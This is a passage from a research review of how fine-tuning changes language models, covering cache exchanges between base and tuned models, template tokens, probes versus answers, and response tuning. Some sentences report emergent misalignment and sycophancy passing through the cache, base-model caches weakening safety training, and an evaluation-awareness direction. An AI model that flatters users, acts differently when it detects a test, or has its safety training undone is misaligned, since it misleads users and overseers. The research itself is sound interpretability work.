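Loos and Eberle classify each behaviour by whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to produce it in the starting model, and whether the fine-tuned model relies on that cache to produce it.

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
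| **Cache is sufficient in the starting model** | German, lower case, refusal, reasoning (Qwen), misalignment, sycophancy | Reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment, if the exchange omits the last prompt token (Qwen) | JSON, parsing, Georgian, Hungarian |

When Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned to answer in German with LoRA adapters of rank 16 or more, its cache made the starting model answer in German 94% to 99% of the time, even when the exchange left out the last prompt token. With the usual training settings, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German when it read the starting model's cache. Misalignment also transferred through the cache. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The starting model never did so with its own cache, but did 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache when the exchange covered the whole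 text. For JSON and parsing, however, the fine-tuned cache produced no correct answers in the starting model, even after training at ten times the usual learning rate.

Some behaviours fit the table's pattern less closely. With the fine-tuned cache, Qwen2.5 wrote in lower case only about 48% of the time. Sycophancy generally changed more when the exchange also included the response. Llama still reasoned without its own cache, but this is less informative because the starting model already reasoned fairly often when told not to. The phonetic tasks transferred partly.

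Loos and Eberle suggest that the training works like learned steering, which activates behaviour the model can already express. This fits the routing account. They note that an explicit request can produce any of the four conventions about as well as training does, so the exchanged cache may act much like an unwritten instruction to answer in German.

The capabilities need information that the starting model doesn't have. The JSON records follow a house style that appears only in the training data, and the parser uses 117 intents and 77 slot labels that the prompt never lists. Unsurprisingly, the fine-tuned weights have to be present while the model writes these answers. This is a modest form of the new-capability account, since a model could learn a list of labels without learning a new kind of computation.

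The scoring also makes the split look sharper. A response counts as German if a detector recognises the language, while a JSON record fails if a single field is wrong, so partial transfer of a capability could go unnoticed. Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole split, though, because a comparison of token probabilities also found that the capabilities stayed closer to the starting model.

The results also don't show a limit on what a cache can hold. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained a cache specifically to carry reasoning skills, and that cache matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to store such skills in the cache.

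On the JSON and parsing tasks, the fine-tuned models still did well with the starting model's stored states for the prompt, but performance fell when the exchange included the response. On the parsing task, 17% to 41% of responses then collapsed into loops of repeated labels or closing brackets. The fine-tuned model evidently needs its own states for what it has already written, perhaps to keep track of which brackets are open, so its weights alone don't fully explain its performance on these tasks either.

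### Transfer token by token

To find which parts of the cache matter, Loos and Eberle replaced the first k positions and increased k step by step. The receiving model processed a fixed response written by the model that supplied the cache. They then calculated

s(k) = D_start / (D_start + D_fine),

where D_start and D_fine are the average KL divergences of the receiving model's next-token probabilities from those of the intact starting and fine-tuned models. A score of 0 means that the probabilities match the starting model, and 1 that they match the fine-tuned one. Divergences of 0.9 from the starting model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model give 0.9. But a divergence of 2 from both gives 0.5, although such a model resembles neither, so a middling score doesn't always mean partial transfer.

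In Qwen2.5, exchanging the stored states of the system prompt alone shifted several behaviours a long way. The system prompt is a standard text before the user's request ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."). The name "Qwen", the comma after it and some chat-template tokens had especially large effects. Extending the exchange through the user's request usually changed little. Including the template tokens after the request added another shift, moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions.

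Qwen3.5 had no system prompt. For its conventions and dispositions, the score was only 0.02 to 0.17 when the fine-tuned cache covered everything up to the end of the user's request, so almost all of the shift came from the last few template tokens. However, 24 of its 32 attention layers keep a fixed-size running summary instead of separate keys and values for each token. New tokens can overwrite parts of that summary, which may by itself make late positions look more important.

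The system prompt comes before the request, so its cached states are the same whether the user wants a sentence corrected or translated. They can carry a constant signal, such as "answer in German" or "behave like an assistant", but no information about the particular task. The cached states of the template tokens after the request can carry both a constant signal and information about the task.

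The influential tokens are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning "writes" a behaviour into positions that stay the same across examples, from which it can affect every later token. This is plausible, but these positions are also influential for other reasons. Models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text, and the last template token is where the response begins. Training with a different system prompt in each example would show whether consistency matters.

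Loos and Eberle cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that provides some support. A training penalty kept the keys and values at template positions close to those of the starting model, which reduced the spread of misalignment beyond the training subject. Because the experiment changed the training itself, it is better evidence that fine-tuning uses these positions than a patch applied after training would be.

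### Template tokens in a true base and tuned pair

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a similar role for template tokens by comparing Gemma 2 2B with its tuned version. They used a crosscoder, a network that describes the states of both models with a common list of features. Each feature j has one activation for a given text but a separate direction in each model, d_base and d_chat. The researchers compared the lengths of the two directions:

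Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

Equal lengths give a score of 0.5, and a feature with no base direction scores 1. Minder and colleagues called a feature "chat-only" if it scored at least 0.9.

This can exaggerate how much tuning added. Crosscoder training usually penalises long directions, which can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model has a weaker version of the feature. The crosscoder may also use other features to describe the same information in the base model. Minder and colleagues largely avoided both errors by removing the penalty and keeping only the strongest features across each batch of texts.

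In the improved crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. The chat-only features also included ones for requests to summarise or rewrite a text, and for the response length the user wanted. These features fit the recognition account, but they could equally fit the routing account, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that tuning has connected to different inputs.

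To test the template tokens directly, the researchers combined the tuned model's states at those tokens with the base model's states everywhere else at layer 13, the middle of the network, then ran the tuned model's remaining layers. The average KL divergence from the intact tuned model's predictions was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start. This was at least as good as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they tested, which had roughly halved the divergence near the start. Using the tuned model's states at only a handful of positions therefore removed about half of the divergence early in the response.

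Tuning may also have changed how the model processes other positions, because by layer 13 the state of a template token after the request can already contain information from every word of the request. The template may also be unfamiliar to the base model, which would make the base model's states at those positions a particularly poor fit for the tuned layers. Replacing the same number of ordinary positions would show how much of the improvement is specific to template tokens.

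Leong and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training also relies on the prompt's template tokens. Refusals in the models they studied depended heavily on information collected there.

### Stronger training and full fine-tuning

How much a fine-tuned model relies on its cache depends on how strongly it was trained. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German at various learning rates, then gave it the starting model's cache for all but the last prompt token. With LoRA, German disappeared at learning rates up to 10⁻⁵, but 64% of responses were still in German at 10⁻⁴ and 86% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, 60% to 62% of responses were still in German at a rate of only 10⁻⁵, and 97% at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

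Other behaviours changed in the same way. Across the conventions tested in Qwen2.5 and Llama, models fully fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ kept the behaviour in 62% to 100% of responses when they read the starting model's prompt cache, while models trained with LoRA kept it in at most 47%. For sycophancy, the ranges were 45% to 80% with full fine-tuning and 9% to 24% with LoRA.

The fine-tuned cache was usually still enough to make the starting model behave in the new way. Stronger training therefore mostly gave the model a second way to produce the behaviour, through the weights it uses while writing. The cache lost much of its effect only at the highest learning rates of full fine-tuning. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it made the starting model answer in German only 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned model almost always answered in German.

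Developers often update all the weights in instruction tuning, and they train on far more varied data than these narrow tasks provide. An instruction-tuned model may therefore rely less on its own processing of the prompt than the main results suggest. The finding that a tuned model's cache can change another model's behaviour is more likely to apply to instruction tuning.

### Exchanges between base and tuned models

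Nobody seems to have repeated the whole design with a true base model and a broad set of requests, but several studies have tested one direction of the exchange. Tao, Jin and Zhao (*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, 2026) gave the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a tuned model with 284 billion parameters, to its base model. They mainly wanted to save computation when a developer updates a model.

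Each prompt listed records such as "yet:vector" with an instruction to return only the value, then asked for the value of one key. The tuned model processed the records and the first instruction. The base model processed the question, a second instruction to give only the value, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A response counted as correct if it began with the right value. There were 192 questions at each length.

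| Length of cached text (tokens) | Base model, own cache | Base model, tuned model's cache | Tuned model, own cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0% | 88.0% | 99.0% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 81.8% | 97.9% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| 32,000 | 0% | 35.4% | 55.7% |

The tuned model wrote its cache before the question appeared, so the cache could contain all the values but couldn't indicate which one was the answer. The base model had to use its own weights to find the right record, which is good evidence for the routing account on this task.

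The jump from 0% overstates the change in ability. With its own cache, the base model typically began by restating the question, and its response was limited to eight tokens, so it may have been able to find the value but run out of tokens before giving it. At 4,000 tokens, the tuned cache raised the right value's lead over the strongest alternative by a median of 11.77 logits, which suggests that much of the change was in whether the base model answered immediately.

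Tao and colleagues note that the cache contains both the records and the instruction, and leave separating the two to future work. The tuned model may have stored the records in a form that is easier to search, or its states at the instruction may have caused the base model to answer directly. Exchanging only the states at the instruction, or only those at the records, would show which mattered.

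A model that uses another model's cache doesn't always adopt that model's way of responding. Tao and colleagues also paired Qwen3-30B-A3B with a later Instruct version. The older model scored 0% because it began with its reasoning and ran out of tokens before answering. Yet when the newer model used the older one's cache for 512 tokens of text, it scored 80.2%, against 87.5% with its own. The newer model had processed the closing template tokens itself, which may explain why it mostly didn't pick up the older model's habit. The older model's cache was a much poorer substitute at 32,000 tokens, where the newer model scored 13.0% with it and 55.2% with its own.

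*KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested the opposite direction, in which a tuned model answers questions about documents that its base model has processed. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.559 to 0.484 on HotpotQA and from 0.417 to 0.353 on Qasper. Access to the documents raises this model's F1 by about 0.33, so it lost roughly a fifth of their benefit. Some of that loss could come from how the answers were worded. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, from an exchange between two tuned models, adding "is still together" to the correct answer "Switchfoot" lowered its F1 from 1.00 to 0.40.

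A base model's cache can also weaken the effects of safety training. Loos and Eberle cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which most of the tuned models tested became more harmful when they used their base models' caches. The cached values had a larger effect than the keys, which suggests that the information stored at each position mattered more than which positions the model attended to.

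Models can also lose capabilities in an exchange. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight pairs of models, each pair built on the same foundation model, and gave the stronger model the weaker one's cache for the whole prompt. On HotpotQA, most of the stronger models lost more than half of their accuracy, although they still did better than the weaker ones. The fine-tuned models in Loos and Eberle's study kept their capabilities much better under a similar exchange. One likely reason is that HotpotQA requires combining facts from long documents, so errors in the cache matter more than they do when the prompt is a single word to convert into phonetic symbols.

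The damage was also uneven across layers. When Liu and colleagues replaced the cache of one layer at a time, the F1 score fell by more than 10% for only 11% of layers on average. These layers differed between pairs of models but were largely the same for different prompts.

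## What a model represents and what its answer uses

Exchanging caches shows which stored states a response depends on, but not whether those states also contain information the response doesn't use. A model asked whether "She go to school yesterday." is correct might represent the error and still answer "yes". Tuning could then correct the answer without changing how the model represents the sentence. It would only have to change the readout, which is how later computation turns that representation into an answer.

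In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam tried to separate what a model represents from what its answer uses. The study covers six base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and whether English statements were true. Probes on the residual stream at the end of the prompt measured what each model represented, and the model's answers measured what it used. For the main comparison, both versions of a model received the same prompt without a chat template.

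### Sensitivity and bias

For each text, Laubrock computed

score = log P("AI") − log P("human"),

using the German words for the two answers and averaging over both orders of naming them. A model prefers "AI" when the score is above zero. Accuracy would be a poor summary, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model preferred the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, separates such a bias from sensitivity, or how well the scores distinguish the two classes. The measure of sensitivity is

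d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The function z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.75) ≈ 0.67.

Suppose two AI texts score −1 and −2, and two human texts score −1.5 and −3. Every score is negative, so the model labels every text human. Yet the AI text has the higher score in three of the four AI-human pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75 and a d′ of 0.95. Adding 5 to every score would make the model label every text AI, but d′ would stay at 0.95 because the order would not change.

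If the human texts had the scores −1 and −2 instead, and the AI texts −1.5 and −3, d′ would be −0.95. A value below zero means that the AI texts tend to be wrongly scored lower than the human texts, so whatever distinguishes them pushes the model towards "human". A general preference for one answer can't cause this, because it shifts all the scores equally. A perfect ranking would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it at a value that depends on the number of texts, such as 4.54 for 748 pairs.

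### Opposite effects on two judgments

The authorship test used 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Two thirds of the way through the network, probes separated human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' answers was mostly close to zero, the chance level, and in many cases below it. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the six models (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Starting from chance, a drop of that size would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 40%.

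The opposite happened with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model and almost perfectly after post-training, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed this.

| Model | Authorship of textbook summaries: base | Post-trained | Truth of negated statements: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
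| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.06* | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.97* | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 | 0.39* | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The table shows the d′ of the answers. An asterisk marks models that assigned about 30% or less of their probability to the two answer words, which makes their d′ less reliable.

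The decline on authorship holds on average, but individual results depend heavily on wording. The average drop across three versions of the prompt was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three. Six of the original decreases remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and three of those six disappeared with another wording.

Other researchers also cannot check the authorship results on the same texts, because the students who wrote the chat messages have not yet been asked to agree to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the human-written textbook summaries are under copyright. The negated statements are public, and one script reruns the main analyses of them. Because Laubrock is the only author and used AI coding agents to implement the analyses, an independent rerun would be especially useful.

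A classifier using only word frequencies detected authorship in the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, higher than the typical probe. A probe on the average input vector of the words, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. The probes therefore show that the models preserve differences in vocabulary and style, but not that the models identify the author.

Those differences vary between kinds of text. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe trained on newspaper segments put the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46. A negative d′ in the answers may therefore come from a fixed rule that works for some texts and fails for others, rather than from a correct representation that the model uses in reverse. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but in this collection the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives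 than the AI messages.

Putting 16 correctly labelled texts before each question reliably raised d′ on the chat messages in 8 of 11 conditions. The post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five direct comparisons, two of which used textbook summaries.

Post-training also changed how the models responded when told the share of AI texts. If a prompt gives that share as 80% instead of 20%, an ideal observer should raise every score by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models raised theirs by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models raised theirs by more than 2.77, up to 10.93. Part of this difference arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

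### Layers and positions of the change

Three of the base models have published checkpoints for each stage of post-training, and in most cases the change appeared during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's value fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and then stayed near −0.50. SFT also corrected the answers to negated statements in both OLMo 2 and Apertus.

To find the layers responsible, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. For authorship, swapping only the early layers was enough to reverse or produce the decline in d′. In Apertus, combining the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with the remaining 24 from the SFT model gave a d′ of 0.59 on the textbook summaries, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the SFT model. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first 6 layers with those from the SFT model produced the whole decline.

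The repair of negation happened in higher layers. In Apertus, it survived when the first 8 layers came from the base model, mostly disappeared when the first 12 did, and was gone when the first 16 did. All these layers are below the point where Zhou divided early from late layers, so this result is compatible with Zhou's finding that the tuned late layers work better on states from tuned early layers.

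The authorship result is harder to interpret, because some combinations of layers scored outside the range between the two original models. With the first 8 layers from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, Apertus scored −0.50, far worse than the SFT model itself. A control on ordinary factual statements produced almost no such cases, but the models judged those statements well above chance. When a judgment is close to chance, a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A fairer control would be a judgment near chance that post-training had not changed.

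Patching showed that the difference in d′ between the base and SFT models depended on the positions after the text being judged, which contain the question and the cue for the answer. At layer 16, replacing the Apertus base model's states for the text with the SFT model's left d′ at 0.43, but replacing its states at the later positions lowered d′ to −0.42. Patching the base model's states into the SFT model at those later positions raised the SFT model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

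Below the middle of the network, the two models differed, and the difference reversed between the two judgments.

| Judgment and model | Largest share of the change carried by the text or statement itself | Layer from which later positions carried nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship, Apertus | 64% (within layers 4–12) | About 14 |
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | No effect | About 14 |
| Negation, Apertus | 23% (layers 12 and 14) | 10 |
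| Negation, OLMo 2 | 82% (layer 12) | 16 |

The OLMo 2 result for negation is a clear exception to the idea that tuning changes only the readout. Putting the SFT model's layer 12 states for the statement alone into the base model corrected most of the base model's wrong answers, so its upper layers could already use a better representation when given one. This also happened when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated statement even before the question appears.

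Some of the shift to later positions is inevitable, because any difference must reach the last position by the final layer. How early the shift happens is informative, because later positions can still take in information from the text through attention after layer 16. But they already contain some of that information by then, so the patch doesn't show which computation produced the difference.

Probes gave similar results. At the positions of the text, a probe trained on either the base or the post-trained model worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss in d′ of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes scored at the maximum, which hides small changes, so the chat messages are the best test. The largest loss there was 0.16.

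Earlier work found that much of the effect of instruction tuning occurs at the tokens of the chat template. Laubrock's prompts had no template, so the important positions may simply be those between the material and the answer.

### Training data and the direction of the readout

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model to test whether training data can determine which way the readout changes. Every condition used 20,000 ordinary conversations, and most added about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. One version of these judgments labelled the texts' authorship correctly, another labelled the more formal texts as AI regardless of who wrote them, and a third used random labels. A fourth asked about each text's topic instead. Each condition had three training runs, all with LoRA.

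| Added judgments | New texts from the training source | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct authorship | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random authorship | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, which came from different AI models than the training texts did. They also lowered accuracy on the chat messages to well below chance. The results of probes for authorship at the text positions hardly changed in any condition that Laubrock tested.

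This is probably because training taught the model to use features that distinguish AI from human news but mislead on chat messages. Laubrock tested this on each text with a probe for news authorship in the original base model. Across the 300 chat messages, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answer scores of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same news reached 0.32 and added little to the probe's prediction. The new answers therefore seem to follow something the base model already represented, as the routing account predicts.

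It is less clear that ordinary post-training lowers sensitivity in this way. The official SFT version of OLMo 2 scored about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that score. Those conversations were only 2% of the official data, and the official training updated all the weights.

A search of the official data for OLMo 2 found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false and no requests to judge authorship. This fits the idea that tuning improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of it. But a keyword search can miss examples, and the many mathematical tasks in the data could have taught the model to handle negation instead.

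### Decodable information and used information

A probe learns from correct labels which features to combine, whereas the model has to answer without them, so the probe may outperform the model only because of this training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives an example of decodable information that the model may not use, from multi-digit addition in OLMo 3. Probes decoded the carried digits about equally well after SFT and after reinforcement learning, but manipulating this information did not reliably control the answers. For this reason, Laubrock bases the claim about readout on stitching and patching instead of on the probes.

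What a probe seems to show also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a probe predicted whether a conclusion followed from its premises with an AUC of 0.96. A probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, which means that much of the signal came from the wording of the conclusion. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) likewise reports that a different baseline substantially changed what its probes seemed to show.

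Villuri and colleagues argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already present in the output scores and that a misplaced threshold keeps it out of the answer. Their tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. The difference between its "YES" and "NO" scores still separated questions whose correct answer was "YES" from the rest, with an AUC of 0.89, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Tuning wasn't the source of the bias towards "YES", because the base version already had nearly the same bias. The 4-billion-parameter base model did not have it.

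A threshold can't explain Laubrock's negative values, because d′ doesn't depend on one. Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal when their 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words. Its AUC fell as low as 0.03, which means that it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The model seems to have attached the letters to the wrong meanings, which no change of threshold would fix.

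A wrong answer also doesn't show that information was lost before the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes a model whose logit for class 0 is always 0. Its logit for class 1 is −2 when class 0 is correct and −1 when class 1 is correct. The model always chooses class 0, but the class 1 logit always reveals the correct class. The d′ of the answers would detect this case but miss information in the scores of other words, so a d′ near zero doesn't prove that the output scores contain nothing useful.

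### Other comparisons before and after tuning

Tuning sometimes improves probe accuracy along with the model's answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave OLMo 2 7B a list of pairs, then some distracting words, and asked for the partner of one item. SFT cut errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, while probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Later stages changed little. If SFT had changed only how the model reads out the information, probe accuracy would have stayed about the same, so SFT seems to have made the information itself easier to decode in this task.

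In a related OLMo 3 model, the score of a probe trained before reinforcement learning on code fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during that training, while the scores of new probes trained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from using an old probe on a changed model. A probe trained on a base model could underestimate what a tuned model represents for the same reason.

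Findings differ on how much tuning changes the way models represent truthfulness. Du and colleagues found that truth probes transferred well from base to tuned models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes for other kinds of truth could detect sycophantic lying. In Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes' AUC fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.59 and 0.62 afterwards.

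These results are compatible if tuning preserves the representation of plain facts and moves sycophantic lies away from it. Laubrock found a similar change with negation. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on statements without negation scored false negated statements above true ones (−1.28 and −1.43), apparently because it responded to whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, it scored the true ones higher (0.69 and 3.05).

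A feature can also be present in both the base and tuned models but have little to do with what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a direction representing whether a model is being tested. The direction was almost identical across OLMo's tuned stages and markedly different in the base model, although the paper describes tuning as stabilising something already there. The direction's correlation with a judge's scores for the same prompts never exceeded 0.05 in the base model or 0.15 in the final model.

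*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models use what they represent, because it intervened on directions for rhetorical style in seven pairs of base and tuned models. In the Gemma 2 base models, the direction was present, but steering along it had no effect. Steering worked partly in the Qwen2.5 base models, whose pretraining included instructions, and well in the tuned models. However, the base models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions in every condition, so steering may have appeared to fail partly because they never attempted the task. This weakens what otherwise looks like direct support for a change in readout.

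## Training experiments on how much tuning is needed

Researchers can infer what training did by comparing finished models, or they can vary the training itself. If a model follows instructions after training on data that contains no instructions, it can't have learned from that training which responses go with which instructions.

### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 training examples with an empty string, then trained Llama-2-7B and the early OLMo model on the responses. This method, which they call response tuning, can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but the training data don't show which response fits which request. Hewitt expected the model to produce nonsense and ran the experiment only to rule out the idea that response tuning would work.

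A language model then compared the responses with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, with a correction for length. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of the time and the response-tuned OLMo 43.7%, while the untuned base models each won less than 5% of the time.

The responses might have revealed the instructions, because some begin by restating the question. GPT-4 found 99 that did. The researchers had these rewritten and trained OLMo again with both response tuning and instruction tuning. The response-tuned model still won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one, though the results varied more between training runs.

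This supports the suggestion that base models fall short mainly because they give good responses too little probability. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives the recipe a probability of 10⁻⁶, a good answer to some other question 10⁻⁸, and a second request 10⁻³. If training makes every response-like text 100,000 times more probable, the recipe rises to 0.1 and becomes more probable than the second request. The unrelated answer also rises, but it remains 100 times less probable than the recipe. Like Llama, the base OLMo ranked the right response above a random one about as often as its tuned version did (74.5% and 74.3%).

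Response tuning is hard to reconcile with a strict recognition account, because a model can't learn to pick out instructions from data that contain none. Any recognition it needs must come from pretraining.

Response tuning didn't quite match ordinary instruction tuning, so pairing responses with instructions does add something. The response-tuned model won 43% of the time, but against a model tuned on only 1,030 examples. That result is weak evidence of how it would do against Meta's own chat version, which also went through reinforcement learning.

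### Training on one narrow task

Perhaps the model only has to learn what good responses look like. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on responses that would be wrong for most requests, such as poems or chess games.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
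| Poems, from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes, from their titles | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games, from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models gave recognisable answers to general requests, except after training on chess. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, like every recipe in its training data, and then gave a somewhat coherent answer. The mathematics model solved school mathematics problems in the style of its training data. Its responses to most other requests looked ordinary but often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how its training data mark a final answer.

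The model tuned on chess games responded to almost any prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games begin in very few ways, which makes the first tokens extremely predictable. Narrow training can therefore override the link between instruction and response, though it usually doesn't.

These datasets pair requests with responses, so the models could have learned that a request calls for an answer. Response tuning removes the requests but keeps a wide range of good answers, so neither experiment removes both the requests and the range of answers.

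### Three rules in place of training

Hewitt and colleagues removed both by writing the adaptation by hand. They drew on work by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023). *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly tokens related to style or safety, such as "Thank" and "However".

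This result helped popularise the view that tuning is superficial, but the base model was reading the chat model's earlier text, which already steered it towards an answer. A small number of changes can also be hard to find. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves and still lack the skill to choose the other 5% well.

Their adapter tests whether the changes are simple as well as few. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token w by a second probability that comes from rules:

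p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score s, which multiplies its probability by eˢ before rescaling.

1. **Ending:** the end-of-sequence token scores 15t/250 after t tokens of response. At t = 125 this makes stopping about 1,800 times more likely.
2. **Fixed changes to 15 tokens:** "I" scores −5, "should" −6 and the symbols that form the chat markers −4. Line breaks, list and heading symbols and the exclamation mark score +1.
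3. **Repetition:** any token that the response has already used scores −1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth.

With these rules, the base Llama won 24.4% of the time against the instruction-tuned version, about as often as it did after training on mathematics. Removing any one of the rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the first, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third.

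None of the rules contains information about what a particular instruction asks for. The published code differs from the description in one respect. It penalizes repetition of words that appear after the marker that opens the user's turn, including the words of the instruction. That would discourage the base model from echoing the request, one of its typical failures, but it provides no information about how to answer.

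The adapter changes only the output probabilities, so all computation inside the network is the base model's. Tuning therefore doesn't need to change any attention head or feed-forward layer to reach this level of instruction following. But the level is low, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of three sample responses in the paper, about the rules of kickball, a really good answer. They chose the rules and scores by hand, using a separate set of 56 instructions. Hewitt doubts that models trained on a single task learn these particular rules, and presents the adapter as proof that some simple change is enough.

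### Small models with known abilities

Nobody has a complete list of what Llama-2-7B could do before tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by using small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. (This is Samyak Jain, not the Jain of *Attention is not Explanation*.)

Some of the models were made with Tracr, a tool that turns a program directly into a transformer's weights. One of these compiled models counted how often the letter a occurs in a string. Other models, with about 3 million parameters, were trained to count and locate letters in strings from an artificial grammar. Both kinds were then fine-tuned to count the letter b.

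In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had a fixed difference between its number of a's and its number of b's, such as one more b than a. A string with nine a's then has ten b's, so a model that counts a's can get the right answer by adding one. Jain and colleagues found that models often did something like this, and they call the small added step a "wrapper" around the old ability. Such a model fails when the two counts vary independently, even though it appears to have replaced its old ability with a new one.

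To show that the models could still count a's, the researchers removed neurons from those that had rarely been trained to count b's in pretraining. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate on data with the shortcut, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough for a model to count a's again, and it got worse at the new task. The researchers chose neurons whose removal should help most with a's, so the search favoured this outcome. But removing so few neurons can hardly create the ability to count, so the model must have kept it through fine-tuning. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points.

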